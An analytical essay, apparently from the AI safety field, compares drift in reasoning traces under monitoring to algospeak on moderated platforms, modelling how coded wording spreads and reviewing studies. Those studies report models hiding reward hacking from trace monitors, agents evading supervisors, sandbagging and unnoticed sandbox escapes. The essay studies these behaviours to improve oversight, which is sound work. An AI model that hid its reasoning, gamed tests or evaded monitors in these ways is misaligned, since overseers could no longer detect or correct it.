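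This counts against the view that monitoring is a minor cause. If Astra had only become terser or better at reasoning without writing it down, its traces should have become about as opaque on harmless tasks as on incriminating ones. It seems more likely that Astra learned which subjects to leave out of its traces.

However, the tasks may also differ in how much reasoning they need. Deleting files takes little thought, so a model that writes less would stop explaining deletions before it stopped writing out long calculations. The essay also notes this second pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to pair each incriminating task with an equally difficult harmless one, such as deleting files the user wants to keep and deleting files the user wants gone. If the trace shrank equally on both, capability would be the better explanation.

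Traces may also grow opaque because models learn from their training text that people read them, even if the models are no more capable and are never penalized for what their traces contain. That text now includes many discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning traces, and the essay points out that OpenAI's explanation does not consider this. According to iFeng, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that this model is less monitorable than earlier versions.

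### A comparison run without a monitor

Strange wording is therefore poor evidence of evasion. If a researcher adds a monitor to a model's training and then finds odd vocabulary, the vocabulary might have appeared anyway. To find out whether the monitor caused it, the researcher has to train a second copy of the same model without the monitor, keeping the tasks, number of steps and length penalty the same.

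Suppose an independent reader can detect 95% of cheating from the traces before training and 60% after training with the monitor, a loss of 35 points. If detection falls to 80% in a copy trained without the monitor, then 15 of those points would have been lost anyway, and the monitor accounts for the other 20. The researcher would need several copies of each kind, because two identical runs can develop different vocabularies by chance. A third group, in which the monitor flags traces at random, would show whether occasionally losing reward is enough to change how a model writes.

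The study of Instagram's hashtag ban used Twitter as this kind of comparison, and Baker and colleagues used an agent rewarded only for passing tests. That agent's plans to cheat stayed readable, so ordinary drift cannot explain why the monitor caught almost nothing from the agent trained against it. This is the best evidence against treating monitoring as a minor cause in general, but the training was short compared with a leading model's, and drift may take longer to appear.

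No such comparison exists for the most capable models, because training one twice would cost far too much. One such model is Claude Fable, which cheated fairly often in UK AISI's cyber-security tests but was the least likely of the models tested to mention cheating in its trace, according to iFeng. Schoen suspects that it has learned both to conceal its cheating and to rationalise it so well that its reasoning contains nothing to disclose. Without a copy trained differently, nobody can tell how much each of these contributed, or whether oversight played a part in either.

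Even a copy trained without a monitor would not be entirely free of monitoring's influence if it had already read about monitoring. Researchers could remove such text from a small model's training data, or tell some copies that nobody reads their traces, but neither is a perfect substitute for a model that has never encountered the idea.

### Drift as raw material for a penalty

Unmonitored drift and penalties may also work together. A model that writes textbook English has few alternative wordings for a penalty to favour, but drift can add more. In Skaf and colleagues' experiments, the alternative was lower-case names, an accident of formatting that escaped the penalty.

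A rare private usage could spread quickly in this way. Suppose that a model mentions changing the stored answers in 1,000 traces, using plain words in 999 of them and the word "vantage" in one. A monitor flags 95% of the plain traces and never flags "vantage". If the developer discards the flagged traces and trains the next version to imitate the rest, the share using "vantage" rises from 0.1% to about 2%. After a second round it is about 29%, and after a third about 89%. If no trace had used the word at the start, the share would have stayed at zero.

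The example assumes that the model uses "vantage" consistently for that one act. The words in Schoen's traces do not seem to be used this consistently, since their meanings shift from one use to the next and some also appear in ordinary mathematics. A word with no fixed meaning is of little use for planning. The model might also just stop mentioning the stored answers, since this requires no new vocabulary. Baker and colleagues' agent tended to do this.

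Researchers could test whether drift supplies the codes that a penalty selects by training a model without a monitor, saving copies at several points, and then applying the same monitor and penalty to each copy. If it does, the later copies should learn to evade the monitor sooner, using odd words that were already in their traces before the penalty began.

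## How far censored speakers and trained models are alike

The studies of Instagram, TikTok and Weibo can support predictions about reasoning traces only if whatever shaped people's wording on those platforms also shapes a model's. Nobody seems to have worked out in print whether it does. Research on censored speech and research on traces have developed separately, and the few writers who discuss both have done so for other purposes.

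Andresen (2026), in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, comes closest to comparing traces with censored speech, but the comparison is with ordinary language change. The Old English word "gesælig", meaning "blessed", took a thousand years to become "silly", because at every step children had to understand their parents and merchants their customers. Andresen argues that a trace has no such listeners to keep its wording stable. *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, a post on LessWrong, gives the hypothetical example of people isolated on an island for four centuries, whose language changes without becoming any better suited to the island. Neither comparison includes a censor. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) include one in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, and propose their account of disguised wording for both people and language models, but the models they have in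 mind post messages for others to read.

The table compares the two cases on six points.

| | Moderated speakers | Models in training | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who varies the wording | Writers, mostly on purpose | Chance differences between attempts, and perhaps a model that knows about the monitor | Weak |
| What removes a variant | Deleted posts, closed accounts | Lower reward, which changes the model itself | Partial |
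| Who must still understand it | Other people who know the subject | The same model, a few tokens later | Weak |
| How it spreads | Imitation, searching, reposting | Shared weights, and training on older models' traces | Weak |
| What the speaker knows of the filter | Guesses based on notices and failures | A score, plus anything the model has read about monitors | Fairly close |
| What evasion costs | Effort and lost readers | Lost accuracy, if the reasoning was needed | Partial |

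Censored speakers and trained models are most alike in how little they know about the filter. A TikTok creator sees that a video failed and has to guess which word caused it. A model's reward doesn't identify the word either, so both can pick up changes that achieve nothing. The *Typology* post compares RL to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. Creators who avoid a harmless word "just in case" may be doing something similar.

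When Weibo deletes a post, the user who wrote it still knows the banned word and can use it in private. A training penalty, by contrast, changes the model that wrote the word. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that the effects of penalizing outputs can spread to reasoning traces, whereas a platform that bans a word from posts doesn't control what its members write in their diaries.

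Wording also spreads differently in people and models. An Instagram member had to see a new spelling before using it, but all copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a wording that training reinforces becomes more likely in all of them at once. The wording may also pass to later models. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post about odd wording in traces, one participant guesses that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on traces from an older model, o3, which would explain why some of the same strange words appeared in both.

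### Selection and intention

A creator who replaces part of a slur with a picture does so on purpose, but RL can produce evasive wording in a model that has no such purpose. Languagehat's blog post *On Thinkish* complains that Andresen, like almost everyone else, writes as if AI were a conscious agent that acts with purpose. The comparison with censorship doesn't depend on whether AI has purposes. The models in Skaf and colleagues' experiments learned to replace the forbidden strings from the reward alone, without being told to evade anything.

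The *Typology* post lists deliberate hiding as one of six possible causes of strange traces. The others are a more efficient private language, useless habits that training reinforced by accident, filler that helps a model get unstuck, random drift, and learned routines that interfere with one another. Its author doubts that deliberate hiding is the cause, seeing no easy way for it to arise unless developers adjust a model based on what its trace contains. Later evidence that Astra sometimes shortens its trace when told about a monitor makes this doubt harder to justify, though training may have taught Astra to do so.

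Selection and intention lead to different kinds of wording. A person who receives one notice can invent a word that nobody has ever written. Training has to wait for a wording to turn up. If a particular disguise occurs by chance in one trace in a million, and a training run produces 100,000 traces, the chance that it appears even once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or just under 10%. A disguise that occurs once in 10,000 traces would appear about ten times, giving training something to reinforce. Selection therefore favours small departures from what the model already writes.

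Wording selected by training also depends on the monitor used in training, so it will get past a different monitor only if the two have similar weaknesses. Wording that a speaker chooses depends on what the speaker believes about the monitor, which is why TikTok users avoid words that the filter may never have blocked. Researchers could test which process produced a model's wording by changing the monitor for one copy of the model without telling it, and by telling another copy about a monitor that doesn't exist.

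### Simulations with agents told to evade

Two studies gave AI models something like a censored speaker's intentions. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) had AI agents converse under a supervising agent to study how people get around censorship. The supervisor checked each exchange against a keyword list, then used the language model GPT-3.5 to judge whether it broke the rules. In two of the three scenarios, a violation ended the conversation, and the agents received an explanation. Before the next round, they reviewed their past violations and wrote themselves new rules for avoiding the supervisor. After a full-length conversation, they answered questions about what they had understood and wrote themselves advice on being clearer.

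In the first scenario, each agent had to convey a number without mentioning numbers. In the second, the agents arranged an illegal pet sale. In the third, four agents argued on a forum about releasing treated nuclear wastewater into the sea, and the supervisor removed forbidden posts without ending the discussion.

GPT-4 agents improved faster than GPT-3.5 agents. In the number game, the GPT-4 agents' conversations lasted as long by round 7 as the GPT-3.5 agents' conversations did by round 17. GPT-4 agents consistently evaded the pet-sale supervisor after about 10 rounds, while GPT-3.5 agents took about 25. On the forum, GPT-4 agents first needed 27 attempts to publish ten replies, but averaged about 12 after ten rounds. GPT-3.5 agents went from 102 attempts to an average of about 27.

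Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded the experiment in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*. Each agent now kept a pool of written strategies, some for avoiding the supervisor and some for making itself understood. The program favoured strategies that had worked, and a language model combined old ones or wrote new ones after recent violations. The researchers tested four models in a password game and another pet sale, with 15 trials of 50 rounds for each condition. The supervisor always ran on GPT-4o-mini.

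They measured evasion by how many of a round's five turns the agents completed before the supervisor stopped them. They measured accuracy by how much of the other agent's information each one correctly inferred, and scored any interrupted round as zero. Both measures rose unevenly over the 50 rounds. GPT-4o lasted longest, completing 84.2 turns in total in the password game and 136.2 in the pet sale, while Qwen-turbo completed about 50 in each. If those totals cover all 50 rounds, GPT-4o completed fewer than three of the five turns in an average pet-sale round and Qwen-turbo about one, so the supervisor was still stopping the agents often.

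The rise in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy can rise simply when more conversations run to the end. If agents always convey 60% of their information in a completed conversation, an increase in the share of completed conversations from 20% to 50% raises the reported accuracy from 12% to 30%, although the agents have become no clearer. The researchers did not test whether their results were statistically significant.

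The agents mostly used hints and euphemisms. One called a parrot a "tropical chatterbird" and Japanese yen "Rising Sun coins". Forty human reviewers read samples of GPT-4o's successful conversations and gave average scores of at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, which included how easily they could grasp the hidden meaning. The agents rarely invented code words, which the researchers attribute to training that favours conventional writing. But the agents also had no way to agree on a code in private, so a hint the other agent could work out was more useful than an unfamiliar word.

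Neither study can show that models evade monitors without being asked to. The instructions stated that a system was policing the agents' conversation, and in the 2025 version included a request for new strategies "to enhance evasion", so the agents evaded because that was their task. The studies also involved no training, since the models' weights stayed the same and only their written notes changed. A better test would give agents the same sale to arrange and the same interruptions, but no instruction to avoid the supervisor.

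### A code with one reader

The agents in those simulations had to make themselves understood to someone else, as Instagram members and Weibo users did. Fillies and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off mathematically. If a writer makes d changes to a message, the share of readers who still understand it is roughly

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where β is the number of changes at which half the readers lose the meaning, and α is how sharply understanding falls around that point. Readers who have more background in common with the writer have a higher β. The best disguise is the one that maximises U(d) × (1 − D(d)), where D(d) is the chance that the monitor detects the message.

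Suppose α is 1 and the monitor's chance of detecting the message falls along the same kind of curve, reaching one half at three changes. If the readers do no better than the monitor, β is also 3. The writer's best choice is then three changes, which gives a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance that a given reader understands the message and the monitor misses it. If β is 9 instead, the best choice is six changes, and the chance rises to about 91%.

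The model that reads a reasoning trace has the same weights as the model that wrote it, so β could in principle be very high. Training can also change how the model writes and how it reads at the same time, whereas a person who coins a word has to wait for others to learn it. A reasoning trace could therefore move much further from ordinary language than a hashtag can.

Fillies and colleagues tested the trade-off on seven language models, which had no such advantage as readers. They took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised up to five words in each, using seven methods, to make 700 altered versions. They asked the models to detect the misinformation and, in a separate test, to restore the original words. As the number of code words increased, every model's restoration rate fell below half before its detection rate did. One code word brought GPT-4o-mini's restoration rate below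 half, but its detection rate fell below half only after 2.7 code words according to the main results, or 3.7 according to an appendix. Simple respellings, such as digits in place of letters, had little effect on detection.

The experiment had no human participants, and restoring an exact word is harder than getting the gist, as the Weibo readers' results showed. But the experiment is consistent with the idea that new code words work poorly for communicating with strangers, a problem that a model writing for itself does not have.

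A model does have to be able to think in the code it uses. *All Code, No Thought* tested up to ten models on each of 28 ciphers, using both instructions and further training, and found that their accuracy on mathematics problems could drop significantly when they reasoned in ciphered text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* suggests a possible reason, which is that learning to predict human writing should keep a model's meanings for words close to people's, and a private code has to overcome that tendency.

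Hiding meaning is easier when the text allows more freedom. Schulz and colleagues' models learned to hide reasoning most readily in a packing puzzle, where the visible text consisted of repetitive and apparently arbitrary choices. RL could teach them to do it there even when it scored only the outcome. A model loses nothing by swapping one arbitrary choice for another, much as an Instagram member lost almost nothing by adding "123" to a hashtag.

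Models already write differently for different readers. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that three open models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often filled their traces with nonsensical phrases and random words, then gave coherent final answers. Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, quotes a similar finding from Anthropic about its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Their reasoning became illegible in a few training environments during long attempts, though Anthropic saw little sign of deception. A trace is closer to a private notebook, whose author can abbreviate as much as they like, than to censored speech.

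### Whether the aim survives

Instagram users still wanted to share posts about eating disorders after the ban, because that wish came from outside the platform. A model's tendency to cheat, however, can come from the same training that penalises it. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, cheating still earned reward from the tests while the monitor penalised traces that revealed it. That continuing reward is enough to explain why the cheating persisted, although OpenAI describes the result as models hiding their intent.

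*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* partly answers the objection that the agent had few honest ways to earn the reward. It reproduced the hiding in open models on two sets of tasks designed to elicit cheating. One set consisted of basic programming problems that a model could solve honestly, though honest solutions may still have been harder to find than cheats.

If cheating no longer earned any reward, a model might well stop cheating, while people who care about a banned subject would keep looking for ways to discuss it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier work as inconsistent on whether RL makes traces harder to monitor. The results may disagree partly because the experiments differed in how strongly they rewarded the behaviour the monitor was looking for.

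The human studies also concern people who posted because they wanted to be heard on the forbidden subject, so leaving it out would have defeated their purpose. The models in the cheating experiments could leave it out without losing anything. The comparison with algospeak is strongest for load-bearing reasoning, because the model has to write that reasoning out to complete its task, just as the speakers had to raise the subject to be heard on it.

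### Codes that a human reader might recognise

Models' training data contains a lot of algospeak, leetspeak and private shorthand, so models could reuse it without inventing anything. *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that much of the odd wording in traces comes from such reuse. Its main example is DeepSeek V3.2, an open Chinese model whose training penalized long traces. In puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model dropped verbs and spaces as a trace went on and shortened "Dog" to "Dg".

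The model's shorthand saves no tokens, though it looks like a new and more efficient language. "Dog" is one token for the model and "Dg" is two. A passage in shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. This suggests that the model was imitating people's notes, where abbreviations do save effort, rather than inventing a shorthand to save tokens.

The model also sometimes switched into Chinese, and in one case wrote a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this error when they type Chinese phonetically, and the model presumably learned it from them. Weibo users made the same kind of substitution on purpose.

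Commenters on the post replied that o3's strings of repeated words, such as "disclaim disclaim", don't look like anything a person would write. Others dispute how typical o3 is, since most people see only selected examples. Borrowing from human text probably explains some of the strange wording, but not all of it. If a model borrows a well-known way of disguising meaning, an AI monitor that has learned from the same text has a good chance of recognising it.

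### Predictions that survive

The steady growth of heavily altered spellings on Instagram is a poor basis for predictions about models, because it depended on newcomers arriving, and perhaps on their wish to belong. A model under training has no equivalent of either. The following predictions are based on the similarities that do hold between people and models, or on the differences between them.

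1. **Word lists produce substitutes, and monitors that understand meaning produce omissions.** Researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with a word filter and some with a capable AI monitor, and compare how often each leaves the forbidden subject out. The prediction fails if the two groups omit it equally often.

2. **The first substitutes will be familiar ones.** Before applying any penalty, researchers would record how likely the model thinks each possible replacement is in context. The prediction fails if the replacements that appear first were no more likely than others that would also have escaped the penalty.

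3. **A second reader limits the disguise.** In one group, the model that writes the trace also finishes the task. In the other, a separately trained model that never learns from the first one's traces has to finish it. The prediction fails if the wording becomes equally hard for outsiders to read in both groups.

4. **Hidden cheating declines when cheating stops paying.** Researchers would take a model that has learned to cheat silently, remove the reward for cheating, keep the trace penalty and continue training. They would count the cheating from the model's actions. The prediction fails if the model goes on cheating as often as a copy that still earns the reward.

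5. **A belief about a monitor can change wording without any penalty.** Researchers would tell some copies of a model that a filter flags certain words, tell others nothing, and train neither. The prediction fails if both groups use those words, and words closely related to them, equally often. A model with little control over its trace might fail this test because it lacks the ability, so the test should use models that can avoid chosen words when instructed to.

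## How fast drift happens

On Instagram, the odds that a post contained a heavily altered spelling rose by about 4% a week. At that rate, a spelling used in one post in 10,000 would take about four and a half years to appear in half of all posts. If a model's odds of using a word rose by 4% with each update to its weights, and each update took ten minutes, the same increase would take less than two days.

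Measuring drift in calendar time can also make it look faster than it is. A released model's weights stay fixed, so its wording can go a year without drifting, and then a successor with different wording can replace it in a day. Researchers therefore have to measure the speed of drift against the amount of training.

### Counting in training steps

In each training step, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the model's weights are adjusted. One way to measure the speed of drift is to count the steps from the start of a penalty until half of the relevant traces use the new wording.

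The relevant traces are from all attempts in which the model did what the penalty targets, such as editing the stored answers, even if the trace doesn't mention it. Suppose the model makes such an edit in 100 attempts, and 99 of the traces omit it while one mentions it in coded language. Coded language then appears in 100% of the traces that mention the edit, but in only 1% of the relevant traces. Researchers therefore have to identify the attempts from the model's actions.

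Steps also differ in size. One developer's step might use 100 attempts and another's 10,000, and developers choose how far each step moves the weights. A step count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both settings.

### An illustration with two wordings

The numbers in this example are invented to show what the speed depends on. Suppose the coding agent always mentions its edits, either in plain words or in a code, and the code's share of the relevant traces is p. A monitor flags some of the traces, and each flag costs the agent a fixed penalty. On average, the code then earns more than the plain wording by

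advantage = penalty × (detection rate for plain wording − detection rate for code).

The odds of the code are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Assume that the advantage raises the log-odds by a fixed amount s at every step. The log-odds are zero when p is one half, so the number of steps needed to get there from a starting share p₀ is

steps = L / s, where L = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀).

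If s is 0.05, a code that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs 9.21/0.05, or about 184, steps. A code that starts a hundred times rarer, at 1 in a million, needs about 276, which is only 50% more.

That assumption is generous to rare wordings. In the simplest form of RL, called a plain policy gradient, the model learns by comparing attempts it has made, and it can't make much of a comparison if nearly all of them use the same wording. The rise in log-odds per step is then s × p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is tiny. Adding up the steps gives

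steps = (2L + e^L − e^(−L)) / s.

| Code's starting share | Steps to one half, fixed rise | Steps to one half, rise scaled by p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 | 266 |
| 1 in 100 | 92 | about 2,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 184 | about 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 276 | about 20 million |

In the slower version, the code is too rare to notice for most of the run. Of the 200,000 steps in the third row, about 180,000 pass while its share grows from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Growing from 1 in 100 to one half takes only about 2,200 steps. A developer who occasionally read a few hundred traces would probably see nothing unusual for most of the run, and then a quick change.

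Either version could apply, depending on how a developer trains the model. Discarding flagged traces and training the model to imitate the rest multiplies the odds by the same factor each round, which matches the version with the fixed rise. RL probably falls between the two columns, because many training programs enlarge small updates and because learning one euphemism may make a model more likely to try others.

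Both formulas also assume that p grows smoothly, but training can't reinforce a very rare wording until the model happens to write it. With 1,000 relevant attempts per step, the model would most likely not write the one-in-a-million code even once in the 276 steps that the fixed-rise column lists for the code to take over. A model that knows about the monitor might use evasive wording more often from the start, which would shorten the wait.

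Speed also depends on the gap between the monitor's detection rates for plain and coded traces. If s is 0.05 when a word filter catches all of the plain wording and none of the code, it falls to 0.005 for a monitor whose rates differ by only 10 points, and 184 steps become about 1,840. A monitor that catches coded traces as often as plain ones gives the code no advantage, however large the penalty. Catching 40% of plain traces and 35% of coded ones creates the same pressure as catching 95% and 90%, so a mediocre monitor doesn't necessarily cause faster drift than a good one. Any accuracy the model loses by reasoning in code reduces the code's advantage, so an awkward code may not spread at all.

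The size of the penalty matters in the same proportion as the length of training, so weak pressure over a long run can change traces as much as strong pressure over a short one. Redwood Research relied on a similar assumption when it reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading of traces. Its reviewer estimates that if the trace's effect on the reward varies one ten-thousandth as much as the reward itself, training on a given number of attempts changes the trace about as much as training on one ten-thousandth as many attempts with a reward that depends only on the trace. The reviewer derives this from plain policy gradients with small updates and knows of no strong evidence against it, but adds that the companies' own RL teams probably know much more.

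### When changes appeared in experiments

Two more experiments help show how these quantities work in practice. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's main study of how to measure that property, Guan, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small experimental run in which the reward calculation had access to the traces. The table compares these with the earlier experiments that used penalties.

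| Study | Pressure on the trace | Change | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | No reward if a trace monitor objects | Cheating rises among solutions the monitor accepts | About a quarter of the way through training |
| Skaf and colleagues | Penalty for listed strings | Substitutes for the strings | Almost at once for names; within six hours for the coin code, in one run of three |
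| Guan and colleagues | Reward for unpredictable actions | Each token of the trace reveals less | About halfway through training |
| Google's run, in Cheng | Traces visible during scoring | Silent cheats rise from 11.2% to 36.4% of all cheats | By the end of training |

Fractions of a run can't be converted to hours of computing without knowing each run's length and step size. The order still makes sense given the two-wording example. Nicknames and initials are common in ordinary writing, so the model could already produce them when the penalty began. It was unlikely to have ever used an unrelated word for one side of a coin.

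Google's figures come closest to allowing a calculation of speed. The share of cheats that were silent rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, an increase of about 1.5 in log-odds. If the log-odds had kept rising at the same average rate, half of cheats would have been silent after a little more than another third of the run. The rate per step is unknown because the passage quoted from the card doesn't give the number of steps.

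This run also has a comparison, which most evidence about company models lacks. In a similar run after Google had hidden the traces from the scoring, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. With the traces visible, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. This is good evidence that pressure from the scoring made the model mention its cheating less, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Because the model mostly stopped mentioning the cheating, the figures are weak evidence of how fast a code would spread.

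The traces of Guan and colleagues' model also became drastically shorter at first, which accounted for most of the fall in monitorability. Once the length had settled, monitorability kept falling, and some traces shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel". The researchers think it unlikely that these words carried hidden reasoning, but could not fully rule it out.

In a second run, the researchers penalised traces only for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly in just one of their 13 evaluations, a set of impossible coding tasks. They suspect that the topics seldom came up during training, so the penalty seldom applied.

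### Two large RL runs at OpenAI

Companies mostly try not to put pressure on traces, so how fast traces change in ordinary RL matters more to them than how fast they change under a deliberate penalty. Guan and colleagues designed three types of evaluation, partly to track the speed of change in ordinary RL. Each tests whether an AI monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, can predict a fact about a model's behaviour that researchers can establish without reading the trace.

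Intervention evaluations change one thing in the prompt and test whether the monitor detects its influence on the answer. For example, the researchers add a claim that a Stanford professor chose answer D. Suppose the model picks D 25% of the time without the claim and 85% of the time with it. The claim must be responsible for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or about 71%, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets full marks for detection if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the claim. This threshold can be lenient, because if the claim influenced 80 of the 85 answers, the monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still get full marks.

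Process evaluations use problems that have only a few known solution methods. In one, the model has to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the distance it travelled before decaying. Experts listed three ways to solve it. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find that method in the trace.

Outcome-property evaluations use tasks whose results reveal what the model did. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes all the tests, the model must have interfered with the tests. The monitor should then find evidence of the interference.

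The researchers combine two rates into one score:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the behaviour, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears cases that don't. Process evaluations have no clear negative cases, so the researchers set TNR to 1 for them. For intervention evaluations, they take the geometric mean of the TNRs with and without the change to the prompt. A monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.25, and one that flagged everything would score 0.

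G-mean² suits measurements across training better than F1, a common alternative that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught. If half of 10,000 runs involve cheating, a monitor that is right 99% of the time about both cheating and honest runs has an F1 of 0.99. If only ten involve cheating, its F1 drops to about 0.17, because false alarms far outnumber real cases. Its g-mean² is 0.98 both times. A plot of F1 over a training run could therefore make a fall in cheating look like a fall in monitorability.

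The researchers ran the evaluations at intervals on early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, during their RL. Average monitorability rose markedly in the first steps, then stayed mostly level except for a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the traces. They concluded that RL did not materially reduce monitorability at the largest scale OpenAI was then using.

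OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that this result rests on "only two datapoints" and that much larger runs could turn out differently. The result also concerns drift without a deliberate penalty, and it fits the two-wording example, in which a code with no advantage spreads only by chance. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) follows the same score through the RL of two models, using a different AI monitor. Its title goes further, presenting monitorability as something RL can produce unprompted.

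### Problems with the curves

One of the declines that Guan and colleagues originally reported, in a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), turned out to be a statistical error. The researchers told the model that it would not be released if it showed dangerous knowledge, and the monitor's score fell late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, but random variation made it look as though it still did on some questions, so the monitor was marked down for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened.

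Their correction splits the 30 attempts at each question in each condition into 18 used to check whether the intervention had a clear effect and 12 used to calculate the score, so lucky results in the first group can't inflate the score. From about step 600, fewer than a tenth of the questions passed the check, and the researchers now consider the scores from that point on too unreliable to report.

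Outside researchers who worked with the released evaluations found a problem with this selection. When they tested three small reasoning models with misleading hints, only 16 to 24% of the questions passed the selection on two question sets, and 3 to 5% on a third. Which questions pass depends on the model, so two models' scores can come from different questions. The same must be true of one model at two points in its training, so a rise or fall in its score may partly reflect a change in the questions.

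The researchers also found that some of the programming tasks meant to be impossible can be solved. The evaluation creates these tasks by taking a correct program and requiring one 5 to 15 times shorter. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid 93-character solution to a task with a 96-character limit. The evaluation counts this as cheating, so a monitor that correctly finds no cheating gets a lower score. When the researchers counted only clearer cases of cheating, scores on the length-limited tasks rose by about 17 percentage points. Models should find more of these valid solutions as they become better programmers, so their measured monitorability could fall even if their traces stayed just as informative.

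These critics would like more outcome-property evaluations, despite their faults, because the other types mostly test how well a model explains ordinary answers. Redwood Research was worried about rare features but had no major objection to the score itself.

### Jumps between models

OpenAI now reports results from these evaluations when it releases a model. In September 2026, nine months after publishing the reassuring curves, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models on its standard evaluations (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). The two findings are compatible because the curves followed single models through RL, whereas Astra differs from its predecessors in other ways, including how much it can work out before writing anything.

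Guan and colleagues had already seen signs that a model's size affects how easy it is to monitor. They trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by a factor of 100, then gave them all the same kind of RL. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. They trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

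A new model trained on its predecessor's outputs, as Redwood Research notes some of OpenAI's are, can also start with habits that the older model took a whole training run to acquire. In the two-wording example, a code that rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 in one model would need only 44 more steps in the next model under the fixed rise, or 266 under the slower one. Counting steps from the start of each model's training would make the second model seem to drift unusually quickly.

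Such jumps may explain why, as Taylor and colleagues reported in December, some properties that support monitoring were weakening faster than UK AISI had anticipated in May. That comparison covers successive models over about seven months, so it can't be converted into a rate per training step.

Monitoring has also weakened for reasons unrelated to wording. UK AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. According to 凤凰网科技, in the weakest sandbox a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated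 actions.

### The missing series

No public data tracks how one production model's wording changed during training under a known monitoring regime. OpenAI's curves for o3 and Codex Max show a monitorability score, which could stay the same if the model replaced one phrase with another that the monitor understood equally well. OpenAI's report on its grading accident, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, also relied mainly on scores. Schoen's list of words that spread through OpenAI's traces doesn't include counts for each stage of training, and Google's experiment did not involve a production model.

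Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so they could count wordings in the traces those copies write. The code's share at two points and the number of steps between them would be enough to calculate how fast its log-odds rose. A third point would help to show whether the rise was steady or sped up as the wording became more common, a distinction that accounts for the gap between the estimates of 184 and 200,000 steps.

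## Whether drift can be detected

A developer who has saved copies of a model can also look for drift without knowing in advance which words to expect. But a new wording may be harmless. A model might write "marinade" in every trace as filler, while a much rarer phrase expresses its plan to cheat. An overseer therefore has to find out whether the wording has changed, whether the new wording expresses any reasoning, and what it means.

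### Counting words across checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. To compare two checkpoints, a developer gives both the same tasks and counts how many traces contain each word. The tasks have to match because a model that moves from mathematics to programming will change its vocabulary anyway. Counting traces is better than counting occurrences, since one trace can repeat a word hundreds of times.

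Suppose "vantage" appears in 3 of 10,000 traces from an early checkpoint and in 240 of 10,000 from a late one. That 80-fold rise is far too large to be chance. Smaller rises are harder to judge. If the developer compares 50,000 words and counts a word as changed whenever a difference that large would occur by chance at most one time in 20, about 2,500 words will seem to have changed even if none has. If the threshold is one time in a million instead, the chance of even one false alarm is about 5%.

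The developer can also compare the traces with ordinary English. On its own, this comparison flags much harmless technical vocabulary, such as "modulo", which is far more common in mathematical working than in newspapers. A word deserves a closer look if it is rare in English and also becomes more frequent from one checkpoint to the next. The odd words in OpenAI's traces met both conditions.

Word counts miss a familiar word that has changed its meaning. If the coding agent starts using "water" for changing stored answers, the word may still be no more common than in traces about gardening. Software that ignores capital letters would also miss models writing "Myself" with a capital to mean the particular copy that is running, a habit 凤凰网科技 describes in its account of Schoen's interview. Counting phrases as well as words catches more, but it also produces more false alarms because there are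 far more phrases than words.

### How many traces an auditor has to read

People can notice a strange use of a common word, but they can read only a small sample. If a term appears in a share p of traces, the chance of meeting it at least once in n randomly chosen traces is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

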